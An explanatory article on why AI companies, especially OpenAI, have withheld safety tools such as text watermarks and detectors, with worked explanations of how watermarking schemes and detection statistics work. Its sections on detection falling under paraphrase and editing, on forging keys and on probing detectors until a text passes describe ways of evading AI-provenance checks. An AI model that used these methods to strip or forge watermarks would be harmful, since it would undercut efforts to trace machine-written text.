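# When AI companies withhold safety tools that would hurt their own products

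## What does it mean for an AI company to withhold a safety tool?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had a working text watermark for years before it moved to mark any of ChatGPT's writing, which it did after a law was passed. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers cannot see but a program with the secret key can find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he proposed the scheme soon after he began a two-year leave at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out. By August 2024, the company's staff had debated the tool for roughly two years and had had it ready for about one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that OODA Loop excerpted. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

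On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would start marking ChatGPT text, but only for users in the European Union. It presented the step as a response to the EU AI Act (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026). The Act's marking requirement took effect on 2 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. A month after the announcement, TIMEWELL (2026) could not yet confirm that the mark had reached individual users.

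The watermark is one example of a safety tool, which here means a technique, program, test or dataset whose main use is to prevent, detect or measure harm from an AI system. A company withholds such a tool when it has a working version but leaves it unused, keeps it unpublished, or limits it to chosen people or places. Calling a tool withheld does not imply that the company did wrong, since some tools would do damage in the wrong hands and a company is right to keep those back. It is hard to judge whether a tool is "working" because almost every tool of this sort fails some of the time, so a company can nearly always argue that it is still finishing it.

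### Three kinds of tool

A provenance tool helps people find out whether content came from an AI system. Suppose a newspaper's picture editor receives a photograph from a stranger. If one of OpenAI's image models made it, the file may carry content credentials, which are signed information about the file's origin and edits. These are attached under an open standard called C2PA. The pixels may also contain SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, notes that OpenAI began applying both to its images in May 2026 and that anyone can check for them with its web tool.

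Misuse classifiers are models that read prompts or outputs and flag harmful use or replies. If someone asks a chatbot for a message to frighten a former partner, a classifier can flag the request before the reply goes out. Customers seldom see these systems, though they agree to them. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI says that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to find content that breaks its rules, and that it may suspend accounts as a result.

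An evaluation method is the set of questions, procedure and scoring used to measure a model's dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. For a chatbot, the test might consist of several hundred requests for help with poisoning someone, plus a rule for deciding which replies count as help. Anyone who has the questions and the rule can run the same test on a competitor's model.

How much it matters that a company withholds a tool depends partly on whether outsiders can build a substitute. Outsiders with access to the model can often replace a well-designed evaluation, but they can't replace a watermark detector. Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, so checking a text for a watermark depends on that developer's cooperation. Commercial detection services work without this cooperation by looking for phrases that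 AI models overuse, which is a less direct kind of evidence.

### Degrees of withholding

Companies rarely face a plain choice between releasing a tool and burying it. The options form a rough ladder, from most withheld to least:

1. **Built but not used.** OpenAI's text watermark sat here until October 2026.
2. **Used inside the company only.** In *On closed-door AI safety research*, a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, collected accounts of such work from current and former staff at the leading AI companies. Among the public ones is a July 2025 post by Calvin French-Owen, who described many people at OpenAI building safety systems and added that most of the work goes unpublished.
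3. **Shared with approved outsiders.** In May 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply for a program that recognises images from its DALL·E 3 model.
4. **Released in some regions.** This is OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT text, which it will mark in the EU and leave unmarked elsewhere.
5. **On by default everywhere.** Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, marks Claude's text worldwide.
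6. **Published so that rivals can use it.** Google DeepMind described its text watermark in a 2024 *Nature* paper, and InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had released an open-source version.

A tool's rung is weak evidence of its quality. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reported that the company's image detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images in internal tests and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images. OpenAI still limited the detector to approved testers, partly so that they could find out where it failed. The detector also attributed 5 to 10% of images from other companies' models to DALL·E 3. A high rung doesn't prove generosity either. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explained that the company was marking text globally because it had no durable way yet to limit the mark by region.

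The ladder also squeezes three decisions into one line. A company decides whether to use a tool on its own products, whether to let other people operate it, and whether to publish the method. With text watermarks, the three big developers have answered differently:

| Company | Marks its own text | Lets others check for the mark | Lets rivals use the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, under the October 2026 plan; software developers anywhere can opt in | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Plans an open-source release |
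| Anthropic | Worldwide, on supported Claude models | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Uses a version of Google's published method |
| Google | In Gemini | By application | Yes |

Each of these decisions has its own downside. The downside of using a text watermark is how customers react to it. According to Anthropic, the watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds nothing to the cost of serving the model.

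Another worry is that giving out the detector, the program that checks a text for the mark, would help cheats evade it. In an interview for Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said the simplest arrangement was a web page where users could paste in text, but recalled that OpenAI was "leery" of it from the start because attackers could use it too. A cheat could change a few words, test the essay again, and repeat until the detector found nothing. The detector could also harm innocent people by wrongly flagging their writing. Rijo reports that OpenAI cited the risk of such false positives, and of missed watermarks, when it kept its 2026 detector off the public web.

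Publishing a watermarking method takes staff time and lets competitors use the company's engineering work for free. It doesn't have to give others the ability to detect the company's watermark, because each company keeps its own key secret. Publishing may even help the company, since customers who dislike watermarks have fewer alternatives once rivals adopt them too.

Only access to the detector matters to a teacher with a suspicious essay. Google ranks highest for publication, yet Aaronson complained in late 2025 that it had been "stingy" with its detector, which left the watermark of limited use to the colleagues who were begging him for a way to check students' work. Anthropic's position a year later is broadly similar. Its marks are turned on everywhere, but *How Claude marks AI-generated content* restricts the text detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers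 and educational organisations, along with some businesses that must check their own output.

### Who pays and who gains

An email company that improves its spam filter gives its customers a cleaner inbox. They may stay longer or pay more, and the company recovers what it spent, so companies build spam filters without a law requiring them to.

A watermark detector, by contrast, helps people who pay the AI company nothing, such as a teacher or a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote a product review. The company's customer is the student or reviewer whom the detector may expose. Economists call the teacher's gain an external benefit because it goes to someone who is neither the firm nor its customer. A firm that considers only its own revenue has no reason to count it.

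In April 2023, OpenAI measured public support for detecting AI text and how a watermark might affect use of ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the results from the Wall Street Journal's report. In a worldwide survey that the company commissioned, people supported a detection tool by four to one. In a separate survey of ChatGPT users, almost three in ten expected to use the product less if its text carried a watermark and a competitor's did not. These users were answering a hypothetical question, and people often threaten to leave a service and then stay. But according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, many Claude users cancelled their subscriptions after the news of Anthropic's watermark in 2026.

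The unhappy customers were not necessarily all cheats, because a detector can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Some of the Claude users feared that a mark in writing they had largely done themselves would lead others to think the AI had written all of it. In OpenAI's survey, 69% of users expected detection technology to produce false accusations.

Whether a tool serves the paying customer or someone else does not depend on which of the three kinds it is. A misuse classifier that stops a shop's chatbot from insulting buyers serves the shop, which is the paying customer, while one that catches someone drafting threats serves the person who would have received them.

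This suggests the hypothesis that AI companies will withhold tools that mainly benefit outsiders more often than tools their customers want. It is plausible, but some of the evidence already fits it poorly. OpenAI began attaching content credentials to all its DALL·E 3 images in early 2024, more than two years before the EU duty applied, although the credentials mostly benefit people who look at the images, not those who make them. Perhaps customers mind a label on a picture less than a watermark in an essay they must hand in. OpenAI said it put images, audio and video first because people widely regard them as riskier than text.

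Companies may also decide whether to publish a safety tool on different grounds from whether to use it. *On closed-door AI safety research* observes that safer models are often more useful, so a company with a good technique has a commercial reason to use it in its own products and keep it from competitors. The essay calls keeping safety research private for commercial gain "safety hoarding". If that is right, the tools customers like best could be both the most widely used and the hardest for rivals to obtain. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for use and access than for publication.

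It is hard to test whether AI companies withhold safety tools that would hurt their own products by counting cases. Outsiders learn of a withheld tool when someone leaks documents, a former employee talks, or the company finally releases it. The count misses tools that nobody mentions, and there is no reason to think they resemble the known ones.

### Reasons a company may have

The obvious commercial motive for withholding a safety tool is fear of losing users, which depends heavily on what rivals do. In Information Age's coverage of Claude's watermark, the analysts Robert Stoneman and Bart Willemsen expected some office staff to respond to such controls by moving to AI tools their employers had not approved. If a company withholds a tool for this reason, it should become more willing to release it once its competitors have to do the same.

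A company can keep a safety tool private to avoid embarrassment, even when no customer would object to the tool. If it publishes a test that its own model fails, it also publicizes the failure. The essay on closed-door research adds a less obvious case, in which a company discovers an effective safeguard, decides that it costs too much to run, and prefers not to publish it because critics would ask why the company doesn't use it. Legal risk is another reason to withhold a tool. A test result is a written record that the company knew of a danger, and a regulator or an injured person's lawyer could later use it. A detector that wrongly labels a student a cheat may also bring a complaint.

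The tool also may not be good enough. In August 2024 OpenAI said its watermark was highly accurate and could survive paraphrasing of parts of a text, but was trivial to remove by running the whole text through a translator or another model. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% false positive rate would be low enough for education. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would flag about 100 of them. Aaronson replied in the Axios interview that most academic cheats put in little effort, so a detector that a determined person can beat would still catch many people. These positions are compatible, because a tool that is too weak to convict a student can still be worth having. Which of those matters more depends on what people do with the detector's results.

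The most defensible reason to withhold a safety tool is that releasing it would be dangerous, and sometimes that reason is correct. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps whoever is repairing them, but it helps an attacker just as much while the model remains in use. The most common reason may be that busy teams don't have time to write up research to a publishable standard. The essayist thinks that lack of time and merely incremental results "likely explain the bulk" of unpublished safety research. That explanation is much more plausible for an internal report than for a finished product feature that only needs to be switched on.

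These reasons overlap in practice. A watermark that is easy to strip is technically weak, and it is also less attractive commercially because determined cheats remove it or switch to another model, while ordinary customers' output still carries it. Willison made this point in 2024, when he called watermarking "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" in a market with several capable models.

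Outsiders usually see only the reasons a company chooses to give. In its August 2024 update, OpenAI said the watermark was easy to remove and could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, but it did not mention losing customers. Aaronson, who had worked there, later said that fear of losing customers was one of the company's reasons, and the leaked survey shows that OpenAI had at least measured the risk. The stated reasons may still be real, since a company can have several and publish only the ones that sound best.

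Release under a legal duty does not reveal a company's earlier motive either, because the company must comply whatever that motive was. Its conduct where the law does not apply is more informative, though it can still be interpreted in more than one way. OpenAI chose to leave ChatGPT's text unmarked outside the EU, and said that starting in one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

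## How does a text watermark work, and how reliable is it?

OpenAI defended withholding its watermark partly by saying that people could remove it too easily. Judging that defence requires some understanding of how the watermark works. The mark is made through the model's choices among several suitable words, without any hidden characters.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic, the text so far reads "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.4, and every other word almost zero. Without a watermark, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "grey" if the number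 is below 0.6 and "overcast" otherwise.

A language model normally picks each word using a random number that nobody keeps, and the choice matters little to the reader. A watermark replaces that number with one that looks random but that anyone with a secret key can work out again later. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi can compare its digits with a record of the moves and see where the moves came from.

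### Aaronson's rule

In the scheme that Scott Aaronson proposed at OpenAI in 2022, a cryptographic function takes the secret key, the few words just before the gap and a candidate word *i*, and returns a number *r_i* between 0 and 1. Without the key the numbers are unpredictable. With it, the same inputs always give the same number. The model then writes whichever word has the largest value of

*r_i*^(1/*p_i*)

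where *p_i* is the probability that the model gave the word. Say the function returns 0.5 for "grey" and 0.9 for "overcast":

- "grey": 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315
- "overcast": 0.9^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.768

The model writes "overcast", even though "grey" was more likely. If the preceding words were different, the function would return different numbers, and the model might write "grey" instead.

The exponent keeps the key from overriding the model's probabilities. An unlikely word has a small *p*, so 1/*p* is large, and raising *r*, which is below 1, to a large power shrinks it. A word with a probability of 0.01 needs an *r* of about 0.993 to reach a value of 0.5.

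This correction is exact. If *r_i* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that *r_i*^(1/*p_i*) comes out below some value *x* is *x*^*p_i*. The probabilities of all the other words add up to 1 − *p_i*, so the chance that every one of them comes out below *x* is *x*^(1−*p_i*). Word *i* wins with the value *x* when both things happen together, and the density for that is

*p_i* · *x*^(*p_i*−1) · *x*^(1−*p_i*) = *p_i*

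Adding this up over every *x* from 0 to 1 gives *p_i*. So over many different contexts, "grey" is still chosen 60% of the time, as it would be without a watermark.

### What the detector adds up

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt. It doesn't need the model either, so checking takes little compute. For each word in the text, it recalculates *r* and adds −ln(1−*r*) to a running score, where ln is the natural logarithm. An *r* of 0.9 adds 2.30, an *r* of 0.5 adds 0.69, and an *r* of 0.1 adds 0.11.

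A person writes without knowing the key, so the *r* values of their words fall evenly between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per word. Watermarked text averages more because the model tended to choose words with a high *r*.

How much more depends on how free the model was. If only one word will do, the model writes it whatever its *r* is, and the average stays at 1. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has got as far as "Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". For an even choice between two words, the average score is 1.5. For ten equally likely words it is about 2.93. (The general formula for *k* equally likely words is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*.)

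Length matters because luck evens out. The score of a human text of *n* words averages *n*, with a standard deviation of √*n*. The surplus in a watermarked text grows in proportion to *n*, which is faster. Take an idealised text in which half the words are forced and half are even choices between two candidates, so that it averages 1.25 per word:

- **At 100 words**, human texts average 100. To flag only 1% of them, the detector needs a cut-off of about 125. Watermarked texts average 125 too, so the detector misses roughly half of them.
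- **At 400 words**, the cut-off for the same error rate is about 448. Watermarked texts average 500, and the detector catches about 99%.

Real prose is less tidy than this, but the pattern holds in every test described below. Because of this pattern, a detection rate is informative only alongside the length of the passage, the kind of text, and the share of unwatermarked texts the detector would wrongly flag.

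Companies guard the key because anyone who had it could calculate every *r* and compose a text that scores as high as the model's own. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that the labs tightly control both their keys and their detectors. But a company can keep its key secret and still let others check for the mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that researchers have designed schemes that let anyone verify a mark with a public key without being able to forge it.

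### Google's tournament

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic has adapted for Claude, uses the key differently. The 2024 *Nature* paper on it, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, calls the procedure tournament sampling.

The software first draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. In the weather example, eight draws might produce "grey" five times and "overcast" three times. The software then uses the key and the preceding words to give each word a score, called a g-value, for each round of a knockout tournament. In each round, the candidates pair off and the one with the higher g-value advances, with ties broken at random. The candidate left after three rounds becomes the next word in the text. Likely words have an advantage because they enter the tournament more often.

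More rounds make a stronger mark. To check a text, the detector recalculates the g-values of its words and averages them. Google's method has a non-distortionary setting, which preserves the quality of the text, and a distortionary setting, which gives up some quality to make the mark easier to detect.

Google tested the method by serving a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

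This is by far the largest test of a text watermark on the public, though it is less informative than its size suggests. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran it, published only totals, and used the non-distortionary setting, which in theory causes no loss of quality. Thumbs-down ratings are also a crude way to detect slightly worse word choices. The experiment does show that Google added the method to a huge product without breaking anything that users noticed.

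### Does the mark make the writing worse?

Some watermarks change what the model is likely to write. In a green-list scheme, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" words and the rest before each word is chosen, then raises the model's raw score for every green word by a fixed amount. The detector counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text written by a person should contain about 100 green words, and a count of 130 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

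A green-list watermark slightly shifts the text towards words the model gave a low probability. For example, a good word might have a probability of 99% and a poor one 1%, with the key putting only one of them on the green list. Adding one point to the green word's raw score raises the poor word's probability to about 2.7% when it is green and lowers it to about 0.4% when it isn't. The average is 1.5%, so the poor word appears about 50% more often than it would without the watermark. Aaronson's rule and Google's non-distortionary setting avoid this because they change only where the randomness comes from.

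Watermarks like Aaronson's instead reduce the variety of answers to a repeated question. With one fixed key and the same preceding words, Aaronson's rule always picks the same next word, so a user who asks ten times for a bakery name could get the same name every time. Each answer is still as good as it would have been without the watermark. Developers can reduce the repetition by varying the random seed.

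OpenAI designed textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, with this drawback in mind. Its lead author, Xiang Li of the University of Pennsylvania, explained it to Fan Xiaoli (樊, 2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article for China Science Daily. If the model is evenly split between "warm" and "cold", half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all the keys, "warm" still appears half the time, but the model keeps some real randomness under any one key.

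OpenAI measures the loss in bits of entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88, so a watermark that shifts the odds from even to 70/30 removes about 0.12 bits. Aaronson's rule would remove the entire bit. With textGrain, the developer sets a limit on the loss, and a higher limit makes the signal stronger but reduces variety. Li warned that settings tuned on English would need retuning for Chinese.

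The French AI company Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026. The paper returns to Aaronson's rule in a mathematically equivalent form called Gumbel-max sampling, but uses several hidden sets of keys instead of the original scheme's one to keep the answers varied.

In August 2026, Claude's users complained most often that a watermark would spoil generated code. Outsiders can't test this on Claude because they can't turn its watermark off to compare the results. Nemecek and colleagues instead ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on two small models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: with the watermark, without it, and without it but from a different random starting point. The third set of answers shows how much two runs differ even when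 neither has a watermark.

Tests on prose found no harm from the watermark. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, tends to rise when wording becomes unnatural. With the watermark, it fell by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama, while changing only the starting point moved it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge that compared the answers without knowing which were watermarked preferred the watermarked ones 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, counting ties as half.

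For code, the models wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the others. On Llama, the watermarked programs did worse, at 60.7% against 63.8%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This drop is somewhat unexpected because, in theory, this setting doesn't affect the quality of any single answer. The cause could be the software or the use of one key for so many samples, and the experiment doesn't show which. Still, a loss of three points on one small model and none on the other is far less damage than users feared.

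OpenAI similarly reports that its Astra model showed no meaningful decline on a range of standard benchmarks with textGrain switched on. Quality is therefore a weak reason for withholding a modern watermark, at least for English prose. This is less certain for other languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations across 11 languages in which both text quality and ease of detection varied by language.

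### How often do detectors find the mark?

In a study of ways to mark AI text, the European Commission (2026) distinguishes between effectiveness, robustness and reliability. Effectiveness is how well a technique tells AI text from human text, and robustness is how well the mark withstands editing. Reliability covers both how consistently a technique works across different kinds of text and how hard the mark is to forge. The study judged the existing techniques promising, but their results vary considerably across these measures.

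OpenAI's figures for textGrain's effectiveness are good. Rijo reports that, with the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). The longer passages are about the length of a short school answer.

Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% for its own system at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is ten times stricter. A company testing its own system also chooses the texts, so a fair comparison with textGrain would need to test both systems on the same passages at the same lengths.

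The independent test on open models found much lower detection rates. At the same 1% false positive rate, Nemecek and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 39% of 200-token prose passages on both Gemma and Llama. At 400 tokens, the rate was 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the models and texts were different and the researchers used a plain average of g-values, not the trained detector that Google's package also includes. OpenAI compared textGrain with SynthID-Text and said that its method "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", but it gave no figures.

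The independent test shows how far detection can fall with an ordinary model, a public method and a simple detector. It also suggests that the figures one company announces don't necessarily apply to another company's product, even if both use the same family of methods.

Detection depends heavily on subject matter, as expected, because a watermark has less effect where the context forces the choice of words. OpenAI called its detection rates for mathematics "substantially lower". In the open-model test, detection in code was only slightly better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of marked from unmarked text, prose scored 0.78 on Gemma and 0.82 on Llama, while code scored 0.55 and 0.57.

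Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the model never had a real choice of tokens for the key to influence. Many of the programs were also short. On Gemma, fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. The watermark barely affects the programs, despite users' worries about code, but the detector can also barely find it.

Editing lowers detection rates further. Fan reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% after a tenth of the words were changed, and to 17% after a quarter were. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark, but a full rewrite will. Research on this family of methods broadly agrees, though OpenAI's results suggest that even fairly light edits can prevent detection when a passage is only a page long. A longer document can lose more of its watermark and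 still be detectable.

Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that no watermark that preserves a text's quality can survive an opponent who can judge quality and produce good rewrites. The proof concerns a capable and determined opponent. A student who pastes in an essay and changes a few phrases is closer to OpenAI's 66% case, which fits Aaronson's view that a beatable detector would still catch many cheats. His view doesn't fit uses such as exposing a professional disinformation campaign, whose operators have every reason to work at removing the watermark. In October 2026, OpenAI described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations", which seems fair for short or edited text.

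### False alarms in large numbers

The operator of a watermark detector can choose its false positive rate in advance, because the scores of unmarked text follow a known pattern. Commercial services that judge a text by its style have no such pattern, and their errors depend on how much a person writes like a machine. OpenAI withdrew a style-based detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. The finding that AI detectors flag too many non-native English writers also comes from style-based tools. Nemecek and colleagues argue that it doesn't transfer directly to watermarks, since plain vocabulary doesn't make a text more likely to match a secret key.

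At the 1% false positive rate that worried Srinivasan, a detector wrongly flags 10,000 of every million essays that people wrote themselves. OpenAI raised the same problem in August 2024, saying that despite its low error rate per text, errors would add up over large volumes (The Decoder, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it*, 2024).

A teacher should trust a flag more when watermarked essays are more common. The table below assumes a million essays and a detector that flags 80% of the watermarked ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

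| Marked essays in the million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

Every row assumes the same detector, but a flag is more likely to be wrong than right when one essay in a hundred is watermarked, and nearly always right when half are. A university that punishes students on a flag alone may not know what share of its essays are watermarked, and so may not know how likely the flag is to be wrong.

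Even with a stricter cut-off, a detector can produce more wrong flags than correct ones when marked texts are rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) considers a million documents, 0.1% of them marked, and a detector that catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The detector would produce about 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so 47.4% of its flags would be correct.

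A stricter detector also misses more watermarked texts, mostly short ones. In the idealised example with Aaronson's rule, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the share of watermarked texts caught from about 99% to about 95% at 400 words, and from about half to about a fifth at 100 words. A company can therefore offer a detector that almost never flags human writing by mistake, if it accepts that the detector will be nearly useless on a single paragraph.

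All these figures assume that the real error rate matches the calculated one, but several things can make the real rate higher. The same word after the same few words always gets the same *r*, so one chance match in a song's chorus counts each time the chorus repeats, unless the detector skips the repeats. Phan and colleagues add that accepting many keys gives a human text more chances to match one by accident. A company that changes its keys regularly, or has a separate one for each customer, should measure its error rate with all its keys in use.

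Nemecek and colleagues found in September 2026 that neither Anthropic nor Google had published how it calibrates its detector or how often the detector errs across its users' text. OpenAI's 1% is a target it set for its tests, not a measurement from real students' essays.

### What a result can prove

A strong positive result on a long passage is good evidence that a particular company's model produced many of the words, but poor evidence of who did the thinking. Anthropic says its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a researcher writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the whole English version carries the mark even though the argument is the researcher's. If someone asks Claude only to correct the punctuation, the text may have too few changes for the mark to be detectable.

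A positive result also doesn't identify the user. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark, and Anthropic says its mark contains no information about a person, organisation or conversation. The published version of SynthID-Text is consistent with that, since it carries no message. But the companies chose this, and the technology could be used to identify users. Other schemes can embed an account number, and a company that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text by checking which key fits. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could reveal such an arrangement, so users have to trust the companies until an independent auditor can inspect the keys.

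Someone who learned to forge a company's watermark could also make a rival's own writing look machine-made. An accusation based only on a watermark is therefore weaker than one supported by drafts, notes or a conversation with the author.

A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, too technical or too heavily edited for the detector to find a watermark, or it may come from another company's model, whose watermark uses a different key. Google's released detector partly addresses this by classifying text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't show when a score was close to the cut-off.

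Many of these weaknesses matter less to someone studying a large collection of text than to someone judging one author. Suppose a shopping site runs a detector over 100,000 product reviews, and the detector flags 5% of them. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked reviews and catches 80% of marked ones, the true share of marked reviews is (5 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 5%. If some reviewers edited their text, the detector catches fewer than 80% and the true share is higher. The site can't say with confidence which reviews came from the model, but it has a usable estimate of how many did. To make that estimate, the site needs access to the detector and an honest statement of its error rates, and the company that made the model controls both.

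## Why did OpenAI leave its text watermark unreleased for years?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype of a text watermark. Aaronson described it to a student club in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. A few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal that a text came from GPT. Aaronson hoped that the company would add the watermark to future releases. Most of the harmful uses he could think of, such as plagiarism and mass-produced propaganda, depended on hiding the model's part in the writing, so a watermark would make many of them harder.

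He also told the students that paraphrasing the text with another AI would remove the mark. In 2024, OpenAI gave that weakness as a reason for withholding the tool, but the company had known about it from the start.

Someone in the audience asked how to get companies to adopt safety measures that cut into profits. Aaronson answered that a watermark might become an industry standard if its developers could show that it was cheap and did not hurt the quality of the output. A student asked him to delay the release until after graduation in May 2026, and OpenAI left ChatGPT's text unmarked past that date.

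### The detector that OpenAI did release

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a different tool that anyone could try free on the web. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) described a language model it had trained on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI system. The model looked for differences between human and machine writing, so it needed no watermark or secret key. Aaronson and Kirchner wrote the post with two others.

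The classifier performed badly. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. If a school ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and got the same rates, it would catch 26 of the AI-written essays and wrongly flag 81 of the human-written ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English, and that nobody should base a decision mainly on its output. It said it was releasing the classifier to find out whether imperfect tools like it were useful. On 20 July 2023 it withdrew the classifier, citing low accuracy.

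So OpenAI offered the public a poor detector for six months while withholding a much better one. The reason may have been commercial. The classifier covered text from several companies' models, so a student who feared it gained little by switching chatbots, whereas a watermark would expose only OpenAI's own customers. But OpenAI may also have become more careful with detectors after publishing the classifier with clear warnings and still having to take it down. Both explanations fit the sequence of events.

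According to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*, OpenAI later said its guide for teachers did not offer an AI detector because detectors in general were ineffective. That was fair advice about the products available to teachers, none of which could read a watermark that OpenAI had not switched on, but it left out that OpenAI had such a watermark.

### The argument inside the company

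The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024, citing internal documents and people familiar with the matter, that the watermark had been ready for about a year. If so, OpenAI finished it around the time it withdrew the classifier.

According to the documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective "when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". This is the newspaper's wording, as quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024). Some retellings dropped the condition, including BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024), which described a tool that could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text.

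The 99.9% figure depends on having "enough" text. Justin Fisher, commenting on the Daily Nous article, pointed out that this might mean several books' worth, and that the figure doesn't show whether the detector would work on a lightly edited student essay. Several books is probably too pessimistic, given what Aaronson had said about a few hundred tokens, but Fisher was right that the number means little without a length. It is also unclear whether 99.9% is the share of ChatGPT texts the detector caught or its confidence when it flagged one. A detector could be that confident about every text it flags and still miss many short ones. Aaronson uses the same number in the second sense in *Theory and AI Alignment*, where he describes a key-holder concluding with more than 99.9% confidence that a document came from ChatGPT.

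Staff who opposed release had worried that the watermark would make ChatGPT's writing worse, but OpenAI tested this and found no loss of quality. The opponents' main remaining argument was that the company wanted to attract and keep users. They also argued that wide access to the detector would help attackers, while keeping it private would do nothing for teachers. As a compromise, employees discussed giving the detector to educators or to the outside firms that already help schools find plagiarism.

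OpenAI's stated commitment to transparency and the good that the tool could do were reasons to release it. Aaronson, the best-known supporter of release, still called it unfortunate in late 2025 that the company had never deployed his method. He told Axios that people could get around any detection method, but that a watermark would be "one more tool in the digital arsenal".

The disagreement extended to OpenAI's leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*. The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI had last discussed the watermark in early June 2024, when it decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. The company also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, according to an internal document, "we risk credibility as responsible actors". At least some people at OpenAI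 therefore saw a risk in doing nothing, too. The legislation they wanted has not been made public. They may have hoped for a law that applied equally to every company, or for one that exempted text.

### What the two surveys asked

OpenAI commissioned or ran two surveys in April 2023, a few months before the watermark was ready. News reports have often confused the two, although they had different questions and respondents.

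In the worldwide public survey, supporters of a detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one. The share of all respondents in favour may have been below 80%, because some people may have had no opinion. Supporting the tool in principle also required no sacrifice, and many of these people would never have had their own writing checked.

The other survey covered ChatGPT users. According to the newspaper's account, reproduced in *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024), 69% of them believed cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and almost three in ten expected to use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn’t".

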